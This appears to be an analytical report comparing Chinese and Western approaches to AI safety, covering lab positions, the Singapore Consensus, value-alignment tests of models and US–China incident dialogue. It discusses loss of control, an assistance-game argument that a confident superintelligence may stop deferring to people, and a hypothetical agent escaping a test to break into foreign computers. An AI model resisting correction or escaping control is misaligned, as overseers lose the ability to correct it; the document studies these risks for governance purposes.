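| Shanghai AI Laboratory | Yes, under continual supervision | Meeting stricter requirements as autonomy grows | Misuse, accidents, loss of control and systemic risks | Mainly developers, through training data and the models that score answers |
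| Zeng Yi's institutes | Eventually, once AI has moral understanding | Real empathy, checked by outside tests | Risks up to human extinction, including harm by people in control of AI | People at first, then people and AI together |
| OpenAI | No, though a model may work out the steps towards a person's goal | Honesty, predictability and respect for limits | Catastrophic risks, physical harm, lawbreaking and loss of human oversight | OpenAI sets the limits; developers and users choose within them |

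BAAI isn't in the table because it doesn't seem to have published a position of its own on these questions, and its chairman's emphasis has changed over the years.

The Chinese framings don't form a single position that can be compared with a Western one. Shanghai AI Laboratory is closer to OpenAI than to BIGAI on what safety covers, but closer to BIGAI on whether a machine may have goals of its own. BIGAI and Zeng would both give machines inner values, but BIGAI's Zhu Songchun regards talk of extinction as mostly marketing and Zeng doesn't.

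Western positions also differ from one another. Mowshowitz contrasts the rules of action in OpenAI's Model Spec with Anthropic's emphasis on character and virtue in Claude's Constitution. Anthropic's approach sounds closer to Zeng's hope for a moral AI than to OpenAI's chain of command. The Model Spec used to have a section on loving humanity, which the October revision cut back as part of what OpenAI called style guidance. Mowshowitz thinks this was a mistake, because loving humanity isn't a matter of style. If Zeng's institute had published a section with that title, foreign readers would probably have taken it as evidence of a distinctively Chinese approach.

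Both sides also use red lines. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) has a section of "red-line principles" that begins by calling human safety and human rights paramount to the company's mission, and Mowshowitz found these principles unchanged in the new version. Like Zeng's red lines, they apply to people as well as machines, and one of them concerns how OpenAI may instruct ChatGPT.

The laboratories differ more over speed, though neither the Western nor the Chinese one is consistently more cautious. Anthropic's chief executive called in September for leading developers to slow down together, while researchers at Shanghai AI Laboratory have warned that too much safety could hold back innovation. But under its framework, the Shanghai laboratory would suspend work on a model that crossed a red line, and Anthropic has deleted its firm commitment not to train catastrophically dangerous models.

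### A machine that doesn't know what people want

Stuart Russell once asked Zhu how people could keep AGI agents under control. Russell is closely associated with a different answer, the "assistance game". He helped to plan *Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), an international statement of priorities for safety research. *Singapore Consensus* describes such games as a way for AI to learn goals that its users haven't fully specified.

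In an assistance game, a person and a machine both do well when the person's preferences are met, but the machine doesn't know exactly what those preferences are. It has to learn them by watching, asking and accepting correction. This uncertainty can give the machine a reason to let people switch it off.

Suppose the machine is considering an action worth *U* to the person, and doing nothing is worth 0. If it acts immediately, it can expect E[*U*], the average over everything the person might want. If it lets the person decide, and the person always decides correctly, it can expect:

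E[max(*U*, 0)] ≥ max(E[*U*], 0)

The person will permit a good action and stop a bad one, so on average waiting is never worse than acting immediately. As an invented example, suppose the action has a 60 per cent chance of being worth 10 and a 40 per cent chance of being worth −10. Acting immediately is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average. Waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6, because the person would stop the bad action.

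The argument weakens if people make mistakes. If the person makes the wrong choice with probability *e*, waiting is worth 6 − 10*e*, so the machine would do better to ignore anyone who was wrong more than 40 per cent of the time. The benefit of waiting also disappears if the machine becomes certain what the person wants. A superintelligence might understand people very well and have a low opinion of their judgement, so uncertainty would give it little reason to defer.

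Zeng and OpenAI respond to this problem in opposite ways. Zeng wants a superintelligence to care about people for reasons of its own, while OpenAI tells its models to support human correction even when they disagree with it.

Two-way alignment was never purely Chinese, since the game with the commander and three scouts rests on a similar idea and came mostly from California. The American adviser that learned students' priorities is another example, although only the machine adapted in that case.

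Song and colleagues also consider what happens when a person's priorities change. They note that human preferences are complex, depend on context and sometimes contradict each other. Among other things, they want methods that help people examine their preferences and update them over time. This goes further than the scouts game but not as far as Zeng, since only people would decide how their preferences change.

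### Governments also mix safety with security

American officials don't always separate safety from security, even though English has a word for each. Xiao (2026), the deputy director of Tsinghua University's centre for international security, discusses an executive order and a presidential memorandum that the Trump administration issued in June. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, he writes that they place AI safety within a national security framework. The risks they emphasise include attacks on critical infrastructure, military applications and malicious use, all of which would fit under the Chinese term *anquan*.

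The *Singapore Consensus* similarly explains "safe" AI as "trustworthy, reliable, and secure", which is nearly the same list of qualities that Chinese diplomats wanted in an acceptable weapon.

Each government has also treated the other's technology as a security risk. Xiao mentions American restrictions on imports of advanced humanoid robots and internet-connected power inverters from China. China's national vulnerability database reported what it called a backdoor in Anthropic's Claude, and Alibaba banned its staff from using the model. In these disputes, "security" is about who made a system at least as much as how it behaves.

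The governments differ most clearly over political content. China's standard for generative AI requires chatbots to give acceptable answers about politics, and Xiao's account of the American orders contains nothing similar. OpenAI promises never to intentionally compromise objectivity through its own background instructions in products such as ChatGPT. That promise is weaker than a law and covers only the company's own products, but its aim is the opposite of the Chinese requirement's.

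### Do Chinese and Western models give different moral answers?

One way to look for a cultural difference is to question the models themselves. In *Cross-Cultural Value Alignment Frameworks for Responsible AI Governance*, Liu, Gu and colleagues (2025) compare more than 20 Chinese and Western models, including Qwen, DeepSeek, GPT-4o, Claude and Llama. They combine several methods and take many of their results from earlier papers, including some of their own.

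The simplest method asks a model to choose between two good things, such as telling the truth and being loyal to a friend. In an earlier study that Liu and colleagues draw on, models chose truth over loyalty in 93 per cent of cases, the long term over the short term in 84 per cent, and the community over the individual in 72 per cent. Chinese and Western models had much the same preferences, and both favoured the community over the individual.

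Liu and colleagues also tested how models respond when a dilemma gets worse step by step. The priorities of Claude and China's GLM-4-Air stayed relatively stable, while those of America's Llama and China's DeepSeek changed more, so a model's nationality was a poor guide to its consistency. However, the researchers describe the test inconsistently, giving the 1,730 scenarios three stages in the methods section and five in the results.

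A third method had models answer questions from the World Values Survey, an international opinion survey, as if they were American or Chinese respondents. The researchers measured how far the simulated answers were from real ones using Kullback–Leibler divergence, which usually takes this form:

D = Σ *p*(x) ln[*p*(x) / *q*(x)]

Here *p*(x) is the share of real people who gave answer x, and *q*(x) is the share of simulated people who did. A perfect match gives a distance of 0. If real people split evenly between two answers and simulated people split 90 to 10, the distance is about 0.51.

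| Model family | Average distance from American answers | Average distance from Chinese answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 1.28 | 1.35 |
| Mistral | 0.93 | 0.92 |

Mistral's advantage is statistically significant for both countries. But Llama is American and Mistral is French, so comparing them can't show a difference between China and the West. One of the models that leaned strongly towards Chinese answers was a version of Llama 3 with extra training on Chinese text, so the text a model learns from may matter more than where its developer is based.

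Further training can change these answers quite easily. In another experiment, training a small Llama model to reproduce real survey results raised its similarity to them from 0.613 to 0.823, where 1 is a perfect match. When the researchers put the wrong country in the question, the trained model still scored 0.786, so most of the improvement evidently didn't come from learning how opinions differ between countries.

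All this is weak evidence of an institute's views. Liu and colleagues don't present any of the models as the work of a state-affiliated institute, and many are now old. A model's answers also depend on the wording of the question and on its developer's later training. If Chinese companies trained on the output of American models, as Anthropic alleges three did, similar answers would be unsurprising. BIGAI's director thinks language models are the wrong kind of machine, so their answers would reveal little about his views.

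The tests might also miss a cultural difference. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their moral categories are mostly Western and may not adequately capture ideas such as *ren*, the Confucian virtue of benevolence. Zeng's use of Wang Yangming suggests that this limitation matters. Even if a model chose truth over loyalty as often as Western models do, its score wouldn't show whether its developers wanted it to obey a rule or develop a moral sense.

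### What could both sides agree to write down?

Joint documents are better evidence of common ground than models' answers, because people had to accept the wording. The *Singapore Consensus* came out of a conference in April 2025 with more than 100 participants from 11 countries. Its contributors include Zeng, two researchers from Shanghai AI Laboratory, one from BAAI, and staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They took part as individuals, so their employers aren't committed to the text. None of the contributors is from BIGAI.

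The contributors defined loss of control fairly precisely, as AI operating outside human control "with no clear path to regaining control". This includes people gradually handing over control as well as machines actively undermining it, so it could cover the slow dangers that worry Huang Tiejun. The definition is narrower than TC260's, which also covers terrorists learning about weapons from a model, a danger the document classes as misuse. The document also says that experts disagree widely about how likely loss of control is. Acknowledging this disagreement made it easier for people with very different fears to support the same research.

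The document is much less favourable to BIGAI on autonomy. Song and colleagues describe AGI as a combination of high autonomy, broad abilities and high intelligence, and say that systems with all three are the hardest to align or control. They recommend research into leaving one of them out, for instance by building systems with as little agency as possible. A tool that predicts how proteins fold, for example, is extremely capable but doesn't need to set its own tasks. BIGAI's programme aims for all three, but no one from the institute was among the contributors, so they didn't have to reconcile the two approaches.

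Zeng's ideas had more influence. According to the text, people should ultimately remain in control of general-purpose agents, though human speed, expertise and attention limit what they can control. It also recommends studying how institutions should adapt if society comes to recognise AI systems as autonomous entities, and cites work that is presumably Zeng's. The text therefore treats living alongside AI as a research subject, while its sections on keeping powerful AI safe rely on oversight, containment and systems that accept correction.

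The contributors could agree on so much partly because they excluded AI policy. The *Singapore Consensus* leaves open whether export controls are justified, whether political content belongs in a safety test, and who should have the power to stop a release. It concentrates on information that rivals might share out of self-interest, as Boeing and Airbus do with safety data. Risk thresholds and records of serious incidents are good candidates for sharing, but techniques for drawing more dangerous abilities out of a model are not, because they could help a rival misuse those abilities.

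The World Internet Conference's 2025 report does cover policy, and it reads more like a Chinese position. Zeng co-led it with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge, and the contributors include academics from Britain and Germany as well as staff of Shanghai AI Laboratory and BAAI, but everyone in the writing group came from an organisation based in China. Zeng, Wang and colleagues criticise "export controls and technological blockades" as zero-sum thinking, and use the phrase "community with a shared future for humankind", which is standard in Chinese diplomacy. They present China's rules on generative AI as a response to problems such as deepfakes and cybercrime, and don't mention the political requirements in that passage.

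The list of contributors includes people who only commented, so it doesn't show that the British and German academics endorsed all of this. The practical proposals are easier for both sides to accept. Zeng and colleagues want countries to share information about safety incidents, test leading models jointly and recognise each other's test results. They would put the United Nations at the centre of the system, but a government could disagree with that and still support the joint tests.

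### Where does the US–China dialogue stand?

The Chinese and US governments have agreed to talk about AI, but have published very little about what they will discuss. Their last official dialogue on the subject took place in May 2024, according to Xiao. Donald Trump and Xi agreed to begin a new one when Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. Officials then discussed AI during trade consultations in September, as China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported.

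The main agreement came during Xi's state visit to the United States later that month. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) announced a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next round in November.

ChinaTechNews's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) sets the two governments' statements side by side. The Chinese government refers to "AI", while the White House refers to "Super Intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI in general. A reader who didn't know this could easily conclude that Washington wanted to discuss machines far more capable than people and that Beijing had refused.

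In early November the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that the US-China AI dialogue had been launched, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. The talks due that month had not yet taken place by the 17th, when EconoTimes published *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, and it isn't clear whether they took place before the month ended. Bessent wanted each side to be able to warn the other promptly about serious incidents involving its models. EconoTimes found no public statement of who would staff the warning channel or what would happen after a warning.

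Writing before the September agreement, Xiao gave a good reason for having such a channel. If an AI system malfunctioned and attacked a power grid abroad, the other government might have little time to work out whether the attack was deliberate. Xiao suggested beginning with named emergency contacts in the relevant agencies. Xiao considered misuse by criminals and terrorists the most promising subject for early cooperation, since neither government wants them to have better weapons.

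Xiao blamed both governments for making the talks harder. Washington wanted to discuss shared risks while expanding sanctions and export controls, and Beijing asked for technical discussions without publishing an agenda of its own. Xiao also describes an "expertise-authority gap", in which companies and researchers know most about the risks while governments have the power to act. The Chinese institutes are on the expert side, so Shanghai AI Laboratory could probably recognise a dangerous model but would need an official to send the warning.

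The governments will also have to agree on what counts as an incident. An AI agent that escapes from a test and breaks into a foreign company's computers would presumably qualify. A chatbot spreading a political rumour might count as an *anquan* incident in Beijing but as ordinary speech in Washington. Without an agreed threshold, one side could dismiss a warning as trivial, or fail to send one because it didn't think the event was serious enough.
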